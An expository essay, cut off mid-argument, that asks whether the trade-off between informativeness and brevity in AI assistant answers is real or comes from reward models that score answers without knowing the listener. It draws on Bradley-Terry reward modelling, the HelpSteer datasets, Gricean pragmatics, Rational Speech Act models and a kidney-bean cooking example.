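# Informativeness and brevity in AI assistants: a real conflict, or a result of scoring answers without a listener?

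## The question and the ideas it rests on

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies have trained to answer questions and carry out tasks for people. In much of that training, a person or another model scores candidate answers, and the assistant becomes more likely to give the kind of answer that scores well. Developers often score qualities such as completeness, relevance and conciseness separately. These scores tend to conflict because a fuller answer is usually longer. The conflict may be inherent in communication, or it may come from scoring answers without considering who will read them.

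Suppose two people send an AI assistant the same prompt, "How do I cook dried kidney beans?" One has cooked beans for twenty years and has forgotten the time. The other has never cooked them and is about to switch on a slow cooker. A short answer, "Soak overnight, then cook for about an hour and a half," suits the first person but could make the second ill, because raw kidney beans contain a toxin that a slow cooker may not get hot enough to destroy. A two-hundred-word answer that gives the same times, explains the danger, and says to boil the beans hard at the start protects the second person, but the first has to search through it for the time. A rater who sees only the prompt and the two answers can't tell which problem matters more.

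### How a reward model turns comparisons into a score

A reward model is a model trained on human or AI judgments to give an answer a score, which developers then use to train an assistant. The usual raw material is pairs: raters see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. To turn picks into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out in this form:

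P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the answers, and r is the score. The predicted probability that a rater picks A depends only on the gap between the two scores, and it rises as A scores higher relative to B. It is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A scores one point higher, and about 88% when A scores two points higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

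The reward model then becomes the target for the assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the three-step recipe that was standard around ChatGPT's release. Developers first teach a language model the question-and-answer format on some 10,000 examples. They train a reward model on comparisons for roughly 100,000 prompts. Then the language model generates fresh answers, and training pushes it to maximise

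average r(x, y) − β × (distance from the starting model)

where y is the answer, the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another), and β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back. Later recipes have many more stages.

The score r depends only on the prompt and the answer, so it reflects the person asking only as far as the prompt reveals them. If 60% of raters think like the novice with the beans and 40% like the experienced person, the best-fitting scores put the long answer ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.4 points, for everyone who sends that prompt. This turns a disagreement between two kinds of reader into a modest lead for one answer, and the next stage of training optimizes for that lead.

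### From one score to five

A single helpfulness score also doesn't show why an answer fell short. The chipmaker Nvidia had been training models on a crowdsourced dataset whose answers were largely helpful but sometimes inaccurate, incoherent, oversimplified or too wordy. For *HelpSteer* (2023), the first in a series of open datasets, it therefore had annotators rate correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity as well as overall helpfulness. A separate score for one quality of an answer is called a reward axis.

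Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, kept five axes, each on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Axis | What annotators rate |
|---|---|
| Correctness/completeness | Whether the answer is true and covers everything the prompt asked for |
| Coherence/clarity | Whether it is consistent, easy to follow and free of irrelevant or repeated material |
| Simple/complex language | Where it lies between a small child's vocabulary and an expert's |
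| Succinct/verbose | How long it is, given the length the prompt leads one to expect |
| Helpfulness/overall | Its quality all told |

Completeness and succinctness seem to conflict in the kidney-bean problem, and Wang and colleagues tried to prevent that conflict. They told annotators that verbosity should in most cases have no direct effect on which answer ranks higher, because good answers can be short or long. Irrelevant detail counts against an answer's clarity, and missing information counts against its completeness. If two answers otherwise tie, annotators should slightly prefer the shorter one. Even so, 31.2% of the annotators' written justifications contain a word such as "concise" or "detailed". Annotators were still thinking about length, though "detailed" may well be praise for content.

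The guidelines in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrate verbosity scoring with a rated example. The prompt gives a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets 4 out of 4 for correctness and for helpfulness, and 0 for verbosity. A second answer says the same thing in an eight-word sentence, though the prompt asked for only one word. It is just as correct, but it gets 3 for helpfulness and 2 for verbosity, the mark for average length.

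Across HelpSteer2, verbosity has a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness, compared with 0.94 for correctness. The near-zero figure could mean that length hardly matters, or that extra length helps on half of the prompts and hurts on the other half.

Splitting the score into parts also creates the problem of how to recombine them. When Wang and colleagues needed one number from a HelpSteer2 reward model for RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, they searched for the weights that worked best and arrived at 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. The verbosity weight penalizes length at the same rate whether the reader is an expert or a novice.

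### Grice on how much to say

Pragmatics, the study of how context shapes what speakers say and hearers understand, had a theory of how much to say decades before reward models existed. In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in conversation normally follow a cooperative principle: they contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at each stage. Under this principle he placed four maxims: speakers give enough information and no more (quantity), say what is true and supported by evidence (quality), stay relevant (relation), and are clear, brief and orderly (manner). Grice meant the maxims to describe what hearers presume about speakers, not to prescribe etiquette. In *The Gricean Maxims in NLP*, Krause and Vossen (2024) count 78 papers between 1990 and 2024 that apply them to language technology.

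Grice's maxims look rather like a list of reward axes, with Quantity for completeness, Relation for relevance and Manner for conciseness. Quantity tells speakers to be "as informative as is required", to which Grice adds "for the current purposes of the exchange", and not to be "more informative than is required". In both halves, the purpose of the exchange determines what is required. Grice compares this to car repair, where someone who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. At a later stage of the same repair, the right number may be six.

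A mechanic needs an exact number of screws. If answers work the same way, the right amount to say depends on the listener, and an answer can say too little or too much. But answers may not work this way, because a novice's need for explanation usually has no exact amount. Each further sentence may help a little more while taking a little longer to read.

Length is also different from amount of information, since a writer can cut padding without losing content. *Language Models in Dialogue* (Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) reworks Grice's maxims for AI assistants and treats the two separately. Quantity concerns whether an answer contains the required units of information, and Manner concerns how efficiently it conveys them.

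Listeners also infer things that the speaker leaves unsaid. In one of Grice's examples, a motorist has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The motorist infers that the garage is open, because the remark would otherwise be irrelevant. Grice called this kind of inference a conversational implicature. It allows a short reply to convey more than its words state, provided that the hearer can make the inference. Surplus detail prompts inferences too. A cook who is told that the oven takes a long time to heat will assume that the recipe needs the oven. If it does not, the extra sentence has misled the cook as well as wasting time.

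### Three kinds of conflict

Informativeness is best measured by how much an utterance raises the chance that a particular listener reaches the intended belief or choice. Effort means the work of producing and understanding the utterance, and length is often used as a proxy for it. Under these definitions, the claim that informativeness and brevity conflict can mean three things.

A conflict between informativeness and brevity can mean that one of two sampled answers is more informative and the other is shorter, though a third might beat both. For example, one reply about cooking the beans uses forty words, mostly on a greeting, and omits the hard boil, while another includes it but uses two hundred. A third reply, "Soak overnight, drain, boil hard for half an hour, then simmer until soft," is shorter than both and includes every step.

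It can mean a conflict across listeners, where different people are best served by different answers to the same prompt. An experienced cook wants the cooking time, while a novice wants the warning about the slow cooker. Any single answer serves one of them less well, but an assistant that knew who was asking could give each the answer they want.

It can also mean a conflict for one listener, where the assistant knows exactly who is asking and making the answer more informative still makes it longer. Telling the novice why the beans need boiling makes her more likely to boil them, but it takes her another ten seconds to read. Better wording may reduce that extra time but will not eliminate it.

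Economists and engineers would describe the difference with a trade-off frontier, the set of answers that cannot be improved on one quality without getting worse on another. In a conflict between samples, at least one answer falls short of the frontier, so a better writer could improve it on one quality without making it worse on the other. In a conflict for one listener, the assistant is on the frontier and has to choose a point along it. A conflict across listeners arises because listeners have different frontiers or want different points on the same one.

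The dispute is about how much of the observed tension is of each kind. When a rater records that one answer was more complete and the other more concise, the record looks the same whether the cause was clumsy drafting, a mixed audience or a real trade-off between information and brevity for a single listener. The remedies differ a great deal. A conflict between samples calls for better drafting, and a conflict across listeners calls for knowledge of the user. A conflict within one listener leaves only a decision about how much brevity to give up.

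### Two meanings of "context-free"

Critics may call current scoring context-free, which can mean two things. One is that the score ignores the user who wrote the prompt. For example, in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026), an AI judge receives a query and an answer and must give a score from 1 to 10 that considers, among other things, the "appropriate level of detail". The template doesn't identify the person for whom the detail should be appropriate.

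The HelpSteer guidelines take more account of the user, but still don't involve an actual one. HelpSteer2 annotators judged length against "what a user is expecting", and HelpSteer3 annotators against the expectations "set by the prompt". In multi-turn conversations they also considered the earlier turns, which are part of the listener's context. Otherwise, they had to imagine the user. Scores that ignore the actual user tend to assume a default one. In HelpSteer3 this seems to be "an average adult", since the guidelines penalise needlessly technical answers that such a person would find very hard to follow.

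The other complaint is that the score ignores the prompt, so that a fluent answer scores well whatever the question was. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) includes a check for this, which rescores each answer under its own prompt, a fixed generic instruction, wrong prompts and paraphrases. A reward model whose scores hardly changed under the wrong prompts would be defective, and nobody defends that. But a developer may ignore the user on purpose, because no information about the user is available. In the dispute over informativeness and brevity, a context-free score is one given without any listener context beyond the bare prompt.

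Bradley-Terry training uses only the difference between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to all of its answers' scores therefore changes none of the predicted choices. This can look like blindness to the prompt, but it is a separate problem. Wang and colleagues note in the HelpSteer2 paper that an answer with a score of 4 on one prompt need not be better than an answer with a score of 2 on another. The offsets do carry some information, however. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each answer's score the average score of reference answers to the same prompt, which left every ranking within a prompt unchanged. But when they then picked the top 30% of answers across all prompts, the picks were less helpful for all six of the main reward models they tested, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Comparisons between prompts,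 and so between the people who sent them, can therefore remain doubtful even when the rankings within each prompt are sound.

### The positions

One position is that the conflict is real because giving more information takes more words, even when the assistant knows the listener well. The Rational Speech Act model has this assumption built in. It is a mathematical model of a speaker who scores each utterance by predicting how a listener will interpret it, then subtracts a penalty for producing it.

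A second position holds that the conflict appears only because the scores leave out the listener, and that it would disappear if they included the listener.

A third holds that separate axes are useful wherever the tension comes from. Wang and colleagues argue in the HelpSteer2 paper that a reward model with a separate verbosity score can distinguish length from quality, which guards against length bias, the tendency to favour longer answers whatever their content. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses the five HelpSteer2 attributes as settings to test how well a model can shift towards different preferences. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) extracted 1,414 distinct yes-or-no principles from annotators' written feedback, and whoever runs their reward model can choose which one it scores.

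Several of the authors named here hold part of the artifact view, but none defends it in full. Grice holds that the purpose of an exchange determines the right amount of information. Miehling and colleagues apply this to evaluating assistants, writing that the appropriate level of detail generally cannot be judged objectively without the conversational context. Wang and colleagues, in their HelpSteer3 guidelines, treat length as neither a merit nor a fault in most cases. None of them makes the further claim the view needs, that scoring answers with the listener taken into account would leave no trade-off between informativeness and brevity.

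## The case that informativeness and brevity really conflict

In several of the best-known linguistic and psychological theories of how people decide how much to say, speakers need to say enough to be understood, but saying more takes more effort. These theories assume that the speaker is talking to a particular person in a particular situation, so the conflict should not appear in them if it comes only from ignoring the listener.

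### Horn's two principles

The linguist Laurence Horn, in *Economy and Redundancy in a Dualistic Model of Natural Language*, reduces most of Grice's maxims to two principles. Under the Q principle, speakers say as much as they can so that the hearer gets enough information. Under the R principle, they say no more than they must, to save themselves effort. Horn keeps truthfulness separate because Grice did not count false information as information.

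Horn takes the two pressures from George Kingsley Zipf, who in 1949 described what each would do unchecked. A language shaped only by speakers' ease would have one word for everything (Horn suggests "uhhh"), while one shaped only by hearers' ease would have a separate word for every meaning, which nobody could remember. Horn illustrates the second extreme with Funes, a Jorge Luis Borges character who gives every number its own name, calling 7013 Máximo Pérez and 7014 The Train.

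Real languages have a limited stock of short expressions, so even people who know each other well have to divide them among meanings. Horn illustrates this with emails from a colleague who was building a house. At first, she called her existing home "the house" and the one under construction "the new house". Later, she called the new one "the house" and the other "the old house". Horn followed the change easily, but only one house at a time could have the short name.

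Brevity limits informativeness partly because there are only so many short messages. A language with 10,000 words has 10,000 one-word messages. If a speaker might want to convey any of a million things, most of them need at least two words, however well the speaker knows the listener. Context helps by ruling out most of the million, and when only ten possibilities remain, one word may be enough. Levshina (2026) observes that more predictable meanings usually get forms that take less effort.

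In Horn's full version of the principles, speakers should say as much as they can given R, and no more than they must given Q. Each principle limits the other, so Horn does not see the two pressures as simply opposed. He also quotes the linguist Hermann Paul, who wrote in the nineteenth century that how much people say varies with the situation, the earlier conversation and how far the speakers share a state of mind. A critic could reasonably read the two principles as a single instruction to say what the particular listener needs.

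According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry, Horn's principles would clash as often as Grice's maxims without the added conditions, and nothing in them determines which should take priority. With the conditions, it may be impossible to satisfy both principles at once, just as some pairs of simultaneous equations have no solution. For example, "He broke a finger" usually means one of his own, while "He entered a house" usually means a house that is not his. Horn attributes the first inference to R and the second to Q, but critics reply that the principles give no reason to expect this result over the reverse. His account identifies two pressures but not how to weigh them against each other, so it can't settle how much extra information would justify an extra word.

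### Effect against effort

Wilson and Sperber (2004), in *Relevance Theory*, replace Grice's maxims with a balance between what a hearer gains from an utterance and the work of understanding it. They call the gain a "positive cognitive effect", meaning a worthwhile improvement in the hearer's picture of the world, such as a true conclusion he could not have drawn before. Other things being equal, an utterance is more relevant when its effects are greater and less relevant when it takes more effort to process. They define relevance for a particular individual at a particular time, so effort reduces relevance even when the definition includes the listener.

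In their example, Mary dislikes most meat, is allergic to chicken, and rings her host to ask about the menu. The host could truthfully say "We are serving meat" or "We are serving chicken". He could also say that either they are serving chicken or 7² − 3 is not 46. "Chicken" is more relevant than "meat" because Mary learns more from it for about the same effort, and more relevant than the third reply because she learns the same thing without doing any arithmetic.

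Mary's host has no trade-off to make in this example, because "chicken" matches each rival reply on either usefulness or effort and beats it on the other. He would have one if he could also say "We are serving chicken, but I can make you a mushroom omelette", which is more useful to Mary but takes longer to say and to hear. Wilson and Sperber accept that their notion of relevance allows clear comparisons in some cases but not all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics go further, objecting that any statement with true implications has infinitely many of them, and that nobody knows whether to measure effort in time, energy or steps of inference.

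Relevance theory is still a better guide to AI assistants than Horn's R principle in one respect. Horn's speaker is brief to save his own effort. The user of an assistant doesn't write the answer, so her effort is almost entirely in reading it.

### The Rational Speech Act model step by step

The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model adds the missing way to weigh informativeness against brevity. In a keynote abstract, Degen (2019) lists among the model's core tenets that speakers "trade off contextual informativeness and production cost".

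A small game shows how it works. A speaker and a listener look at three faces. The first has a moustache, the second has glasses and a moustache, and the third has glasses and a hat. The speaker has one face in mind and may say "moustache", "glasses" or "hat".

The calculation starts with a literal listener, who rules out the faces that a word does not fit and divides belief among the others according to how likely each was beforehand:

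P(meaning | utterance, context) ∝ (1 if the utterance is true of the meaning, otherwise 0) × P(meaning)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". If all three faces are equally likely at the start, this listener gives the second and third faces a 50% chance each after hearing "glasses", and is certain of the third after hearing "hat".

The speaker then gives each possible utterance a utility:

U = ln P(meaning | utterance, context) − k × length

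The first term is the natural logarithm of the probability that the listener arrives at the intended meaning. It is 0 when the listener is certain to get it right and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the speaker never says something that would make the listener rule out the truth. The second term penalizes length, and the weight k sets the penalty for each extra unit.

Next, the speaker chooses by a softmax rule, under which better utterances are more likely but not certain:

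P(utterance | meaning, context) = exp(α × U) / (sum of exp(α × U) over all the utterances available)

At α = 0 the speaker picks at random, and as α grows the speaker picks the best utterance more and more reliably. Every utterance in the game is one word long, so the cost cancels out. With α = 1, a speaker who means the third face says "hat" two thirds of the time and "glasses" one third, while a speaker who means the second face says "glasses" and "moustache" equally often.

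Finally, a pragmatic listener reasons backwards from that speaker:

P(meaning | utterance, context) ∝ P(utterance | meaning, context) × P(meaning)

On hearing "glasses", this listener compares one half with one third and gives the second face a probability of 60%, because a speaker who meant the third face would probably have said "hat". The word now conveys more than it literally means, like the remark about the garage in Grice's example.

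Length has played no part so far. Now let the speaker also say "glasses and moustache", which is three words long and leaves even a literal listener certain of the second face. Its utility is −3k, while the utility of "glasses" is ln 0.5 − k, or about −0.69 − k. The longer phrase is better only if k is below about 0.35. The best choice therefore depends on k, even though the model specifies the listener's response to every possible utterance.

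Hu, Levy and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Scalable pragmatic communication via self-supervision*, include context in the formula for the listener's interpretation, but their cost term depends only on the utterance. Better knowledge of the context therefore changes what a word will convey without changing its cost. However, this cost depends on how rare a word is rather than how long it is, and a short word can be rare.

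### How well the model fits people

RSA's fit to human behaviour would support the case for a real conflict only if the cost term helped to produce that fit. It didn't in one well-known test. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy, 2020) compared RSA's predictions with people's choices in an online experiment, where they heard a word and chose among three faces like those above. The correlation was 0.98 with the cost of every utterance set to zero. This is good evidence that people reason about what a speaker could have said, but it doesn't show that speakers give up information to save words.

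The evidence on speakers is weaker. Hu and colleagues used a game in which one player describes one of three coloured squares and the other picks it out. People's words depended on the other squares, and in one example they called nearly the same colour "gray" in one set and "purple" in another. Listener models that reasoned about the speaker chose the right square about 87% of the time, compared with 83.4% for a literal listener model. But speaker models that reasoned about the listener matched people's words significantly less well than a simple speaker model that ignored the other squares.

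People also say more than the basic model predicts. In *Learning in the Rational Speech Acts Model*, Monroe and Potts (2015) give the example of a speaker who says "the man with the long beard and sweater" when all the candidates are men and either the beard or the sweater would identify him. They suggest that speakers may mention certain features out of habit, add detail in case the listener doesn't draw inferences, or find the optimal description too hard to work out.

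Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2019), in *When redundancy is useful*, respond with an RSA model in which seemingly redundant words can be worth the effort because they are informative. This keeps the trade-off but makes the theory harder to refute. If a description is longer than expected, a researcher can conclude either that the extra words took little effort or that they were useful. To test the model's cost term properly, researchers would need to measure informativeness and effort separately from the speaker's choice.

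### What RSA speakers and listeners jointly optimize

Speaker and listener can go on reasoning about each other, each taking the other's latest strategy into account. Zaslavsky and colleagues proved that this process optimizes a definite quantity:

G = H(utterance | meaning) + α × (average utility)

H(utterance | meaning) is the entropy of the speaker's choice, which measures how unpredictable the wording is once the meaning is fixed. The speaker's step and the listener's step each raise G or leave it unchanged. Zaslavsky and colleagues call this a trade-off between utility and communicative effort. They measure effort by how far the speaker departs from choosing words at random, so choosing words more precisely counts as more effort.

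This trade-off differs from the one between information and length, because the utility already accounts for length through its cost term. The RSA speaker therefore trades being understood against being brief, and also trades the resulting utility against the precision needed to achieve it. The proof also showed that more rounds of reasoning don't always improve average utility, contrary to a common belief. In one simulation, utility rose with more reasoning at α = 1.2 and fell at α = 0.9.

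Zaslavsky and colleagues then propose a variant based on rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory concerned with how much a message can be compressed for a given level of accuracy. In this variant, speaker and listener minimize

F = I(meaning; utterance) − α × (average utility)

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that the utterance carries about the meaning. The difference shows up if the game has an extra word, such as "friend", that fits every face. At α = 0.5, where accuracy counts for little, the RSA speaker uses all the words almost at random. The rate-distortion speaker just says "friend" every time, which is equally uninformative but a more natural way of not bothering. On the human data, the variant's correlation was 0.97, nearly the same as RSA's.

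In the rate-distortion account, a conflict remains even when the listener is fully known, because conveying more about the speaker's meaning always takes more bits. But a rare short word can carry more bits than a long stock phrase, so more bits require more words only when no suitable shorter message is left.

The variant's results also depend heavily on the assumed costs. In the simplest version, where every utterance costs the same and the listener interprets as well as possible, each bit of information adds exactly one bit's worth of average utility, and F reduces to (1 − α) × I plus a constant. The best speaker then conveys as little as possible when α is below 1 and as much as possible when α is above 1, with no range of compromises between them. A graded choice between short and long answers requires longer answers to cost more and add less and less, as they do in the three-answer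 example below.

### Three answers to one question

The novice who is about to cook kidney beans in a slow cooker could get an answer of one, three or eight sentences from an assistant. With these answers, she would cook the beans safely with probability 0.60, 0.90 and 0.99, respectively. An experienced cook who asks the same question already knows the danger, so his probabilities would be 0.98, 0.985 and 0.99. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. The table gives the utility of each answer, ln P − k × length.

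| Listener | k | One sentence | Three sentences | Eight sentences | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0 | −0.511 | −0.105 | −0.010 | Eight |
| Novice | 0.01 | −0.521 | −0.135 | −0.090 | Eight |
| Novice | 0.05 | −0.561 | −0.255 | −0.410 | Three |
| Novice | 0.25 | −0.761 | −0.855 | −2.010 | One |
| Experienced cook | 0 | −0.020 | −0.015 | −0.010 | Eight |
| Experienced cook | 0.01 | −0.030 | −0.045 | −0.090 | One |
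| Experienced cook | 0.05 | −0.070 | −0.165 | −0.410 | One |
| Experienced cook | 0.25 | −0.270 | −0.765 | −2.010 | One |

At k = 0.05, an extra sentence is worth adding only if it multiplies the chance of success by at least e^0.05, or about 1.05. Going from one sentence to three needs to raise the novice's chance by a factor of about 1.11, and it raises it by a factor of 1.5. Going from three to eight needs a factor of about 1.28, but the increase is only 1.1. So three sentences is the best length. A softmax speaker with α = 1 would choose the three-sentence answer only 39% of the time, because the utilities are close. With α = 10, it would choose that answer 79% of the time.

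For the novice, the best answer depends heavily on k. The eight-sentence answer is best when k is below about 0.019, the three-sentence answer is best between about 0.019 and 0.203, and the one-sentence answer is best above that. Two developers who knew everything about her could still reasonably disagree about what the assistant should say if they valued her time differently.

For the experienced cook, the short answer scores higher at all three positive weights in the table and stays ahead until k falls to about 0.0025. Once the assistant knows that the cook is asking, most of the apparent disagreement over k disappears, and a developer hardly needs to think about how much to penalize each sentence. This is a large concession to the view that the conflict comes from ignoring the listener.

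Even so, at k = 0 the eight-sentence answer is best for him, because it raises his chance of success from 98% to 99%. All three answers remain on his trade-off frontier. The frontier would shrink to a single answer only if the extra sentences added nothing, as they might for a cook who needed only one forgotten number. Some listeners are probably in that position for some questions, but the conflict would be only an artifact of scoring if every listener were in that position for every question.

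One weakness of the example is that it considers only three answers. A better writer might reach 0.99 for the novice in three sentences, which would push the eight-sentence answer off the frontier. Comparing the best possible answers within each length limit avoids this problem. Raising the limit can never make the best answer worse, since the shorter answers are still allowed. Whether it makes the best answer better depends on the listener and the question, and can't be determined from theory alone.

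### Would an ideal reader want a short answer?

RSA and relevance theory both assume that effort counts against an utterance. We can test how much depends on this assumption by asking whether a reader who took in any text instantly and without error would ever prefer the shorter answer.

A theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s suggests that she wouldn't. One source of information is at least as informative as another if every decision maker who reasons by probability can expect to do at least as well with it. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that, by the theorem, this holds exactly when someone with the first source could generate the second from it by adding randomness. If a long answer contains a short answer word for word, anyone can recover the short answer by deleting the rest, so the long answer is at least as informative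 for every ideal reader. Two answers with different contents often can't be ranked this way. For example, if one covers food safety and the other covers flavour, some cooks will do better with the first and others with the second.

The statistician I. J. Good gave a related argument in 1967, which Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, sets out in detail. Let f be an action and E a piece of evidence that someone might learn. Then

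(sum over E of P(E) × the best expected utility after learning E) ≥ (the best expected utility now)

In Neth's example, a bet on either of two horses wins $1 if the horse wins and loses $2 if it doesn't. Each horse has an even chance of winning, so betting loses 50 cents on average and the sensible choice is not to bet. But one horse's chance rises to three-quarters in rain, and the other's does in sunshine. Someone who hears an accurate forecast first can bet on the right horse and expect to gain 25 cents. If the forecast could not change the decision, hearing it would do no harm. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* quotes Leonard Savage on this point: "the person is free to ignore the observation".

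For an ideal reader making her own decision, then, brevity is valuable only because words take time and effort to produce and process. Neth treats this as the plain exception to Good's argument, since nobody needs to read every review before buying a vacuum cleaner. Savage's freedom to ignore information also takes effort to use in practice, because a reader must find the useful part before she can ignore the rest. An experienced cook can use an answer more easily if it starts with the cooking time and then explains the danger than if an answer of the same length ends with the cooking time. Part of the conflict between informativeness and brevity therefore comes from presenting information in a bad order.

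Two other exceptions to Good's argument apply to assistants. Neth shows that it can be worth refusing even free and true information if you suspect that you may draw the wrong conclusions from it. Many readers of long answers have reason to suspect this. Neth also notes that the argument fails when one person decides what another should learn, which an assistant does whenever it chooses how much to say. Suppose the novice wrongly believes that her slow cooker boils its contents. If the assistant says only to boil the beans hard on the stove, she will be safe. If it adds, truthfully, that boiling destroys the toxin, she may decide to use the slow cooker instead. The longer answer is then worse even if reading takes no effort, though another sentence about slow cookers would correct her mistake.

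Wheeler describes another exception, from game theory. In one game, a player earns 2 when neither side knows the true state of the world, but at most 1.5 when she alone learns it and her opponent knows that she has. She earns less because the opponent changes strategy in response. This matters in bargaining, but it has little bearing on the cook, who has no opponent reacting to what she knows.

### Does one formula mean one aim?

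An RSA speaker maximizes a single quantity, so someone who doubts that the conflict is real could argue that the speaker has only one objective, which is to communicate successfully without excessive length. On this view, the penalty for length is not a rival aim. Drivers similarly want to save petrol on the way to work, but this doesn't give them a goal of not driving that conflicts with getting there.

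Two quantities can still conflict after they are added together. *Optimization models of natural communication* (Ferrer-i-Cancho, 2014) reviews a family of models that explain patterns in word frequency with a linear function combining two principles, maximizing the information that words carry about meanings and minimizing the entropy of the word forms. The two principles remain distinct even though the function has a single value. Likewise, the formula picks one of the three answers about beans for each k, but it doesn't make the eight-sentence answer shorter or the one-sentence answer safer for the novice.

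The best answer also depends on how the formula combines the two quantities. Relevance theorists sometimes describe efficiency as the best ratio of benefit to cost. If the assistant maximized the probability of success per sentence, the novice's three answers would score 0.60, 0.30 and 0.12, and she would get the answer that fails 40% of the time. Wilson and Sperber avoid this kind of result by requiring an utterance to be relevant enough to be worth processing, and to be the most relevant one that the speaker is able and willing to produce. The concept of utility doesn't determine whether to use a ratio, a difference or a minimum standard. That choice is a judgement about how to weigh information against effort.

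Whether this counts as a conflict of objectives depends partly on whether the same person gets the benefit of the information and bears the effort of reading it. In Horn's account, the speaker gains from brevity and the hearer gains from information, so their interests differ. When someone asks an AI assistant a question, both the benefit and the effort are hers, so she faces a trade-off within her own interests. k is then how much chance of success she would give up to avoid reading another sentence. Two novices who know the same things about beans may have different values of k if one has a free evening and the other has guests at the door. If the developer also wants short answers because computation costs money, the developer's interests can conflict with the user's.

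An assistant that knew what its user already believed would therefore still need to know how much she values her time and what the stakes are. In the term ln P, tough beans and food poisoning count as equal failures. A speaker who cares about the difference should accept a longer answer when the risk is food poisoning, even if the extra sentences raise the chance of success by the same amount in both cases.

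## The case that the conflict comes from scoring answers without a listener

The chances of success in the kidney-bean example belonged to a novice and an experienced cook, and nobody could have estimated them from the prompt alone. The artifact view builds on this. As an explicit argument it runs:

1. The listener's purpose determines how informative an answer is and how much of it is surplus.
2. People send the same prompt for different purposes, and a context-free score averages over them.
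3. An average over people can show a dilemma that none of them faces.
4. So a conflict between informativeness and brevity in context-free scores may disappear once the scores include the listener.

The conclusion says "may". Getting from "may" to "does" takes two further conditions, and most of the trouble lies there.

### Purpose decides what counts as too much

Grice came close to dropping his own rule against saying too much. He noted that someone might call excess information "merely a waste of time" rather than a failure to cooperate, and that the maxim of relevance would have the same effect as the rule. His maxim of brevity rules out only "unnecessary prolixity". On this reading, speakers have no separate duty to be brief, because an answer that says everything the listener's purpose calls for and nothing else is already the right length.

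This works neatly only if each piece of information is either relevant or irrelevant, but relevance often comes in degrees. Wasted time is also what the models in the previous section subtract as cost.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, put the listener's purpose into the mathematics. In their example, a friend is about to step into a busy street. A remark about a passing cloud and a remark about an oncoming car could reduce her uncertainty about the world equally, but only the car matters to her. They therefore value an utterance by what the listener will do after hearing it:

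U(utterance) = sum over actions of P(listener takes the action | utterance) × (reward of the action)

In their simulations, the listener picks one of three coloured shapes, and the speaker can state the value of one colour or one shape. Whether a true message about blue shapes is useful depends on the options. A speaker who cared only about true beliefs chose among the true messages at random and earned the listener 0.54 points on average, compared with 1.28 for a speaker who considered the listener's options. Part of that gain came from exaggeration, since the second speaker told the truth only 36% of the time. The messages all have the same form, so the simulations support the first premise but don't test brevity.

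A user who is just curious has no obvious decision to make. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) applies the same approach to answers to "why?" questions and allows the listener's decision problem to be very abstract. This keeps the premise general, but an abstract decision problem gives an assistant little help in choosing how many sentences to write.

### An average that suits nobody

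Suppose that half of the people who send a prompt are experts and half are novices, and that three possible answers have these (invented) values for them:

| Answer | Worth to experts | Worth to novices | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Middling | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Long | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

A rater who sees only the prompt and scores each answer by its average value to experts and novices ranks the medium-length answer highest, even though no expert or novice would choose it. An assistant that knew who was asking would give experts the short answer and novices the long one, and its answers would average 0.95. That is 0.25 higher than the medium-length answer's average, a gap more than twice the difference between the rater's highest and lowest scores.

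All three answers lie on a trade-off frontier between the experts' benefit and the novices' benefit. From these blind scores, a developer could easily mistake this conflict between listeners for a trade-off between completeness and conciseness, with a sensible compromise in the middle.

How much an assistant gains from knowing the listener depends on the share of experts in the audience. The medium-length answer has the highest average score when experts make up between 40% and 62.5% of the audience. If 90% are experts, the short answer already averages 0.92, and matching answers to listeners raises the average only to 0.99.

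If everyone must get the same answer, the middling one is the best choice, and it rightly gets the highest blind score. But that score isn't evidence about what any one person wants.

### Why comparisons don't even give the average

The argument so far has assumed that raters report how much each answer is worth. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a model fitted to such numerical ratings by least squares converges on the average utility. But reward models usually learn from comparisons, which give a different result.

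Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects raters' judgements but isn't an input to the reward model. The listener whom a rater has in mind is hidden context in this sense. Their main theorem is that Bradley-Terry training, given unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of answers, ranks answers by their Borda count. The name comes from a voting rule under which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. Here it means

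Borda count of A = average over the other answers B of P(a random rater prefers A to B)

The reason lies in how the model fits the data. Leaving aside a small technical correction, the best-fitting scores satisfy this condition for every answer A:

sum over B of the predicted P(A beats B) = sum over B of the observed share of raters who prefer A to B

If the predicted total were too low, raising A's score would improve the fit. An answer that wins more often must therefore have a higher predicted total, which in the Bradley-Terry model means a higher score. How strongly anyone prefers an answer matters only if it changes how often the answer wins.

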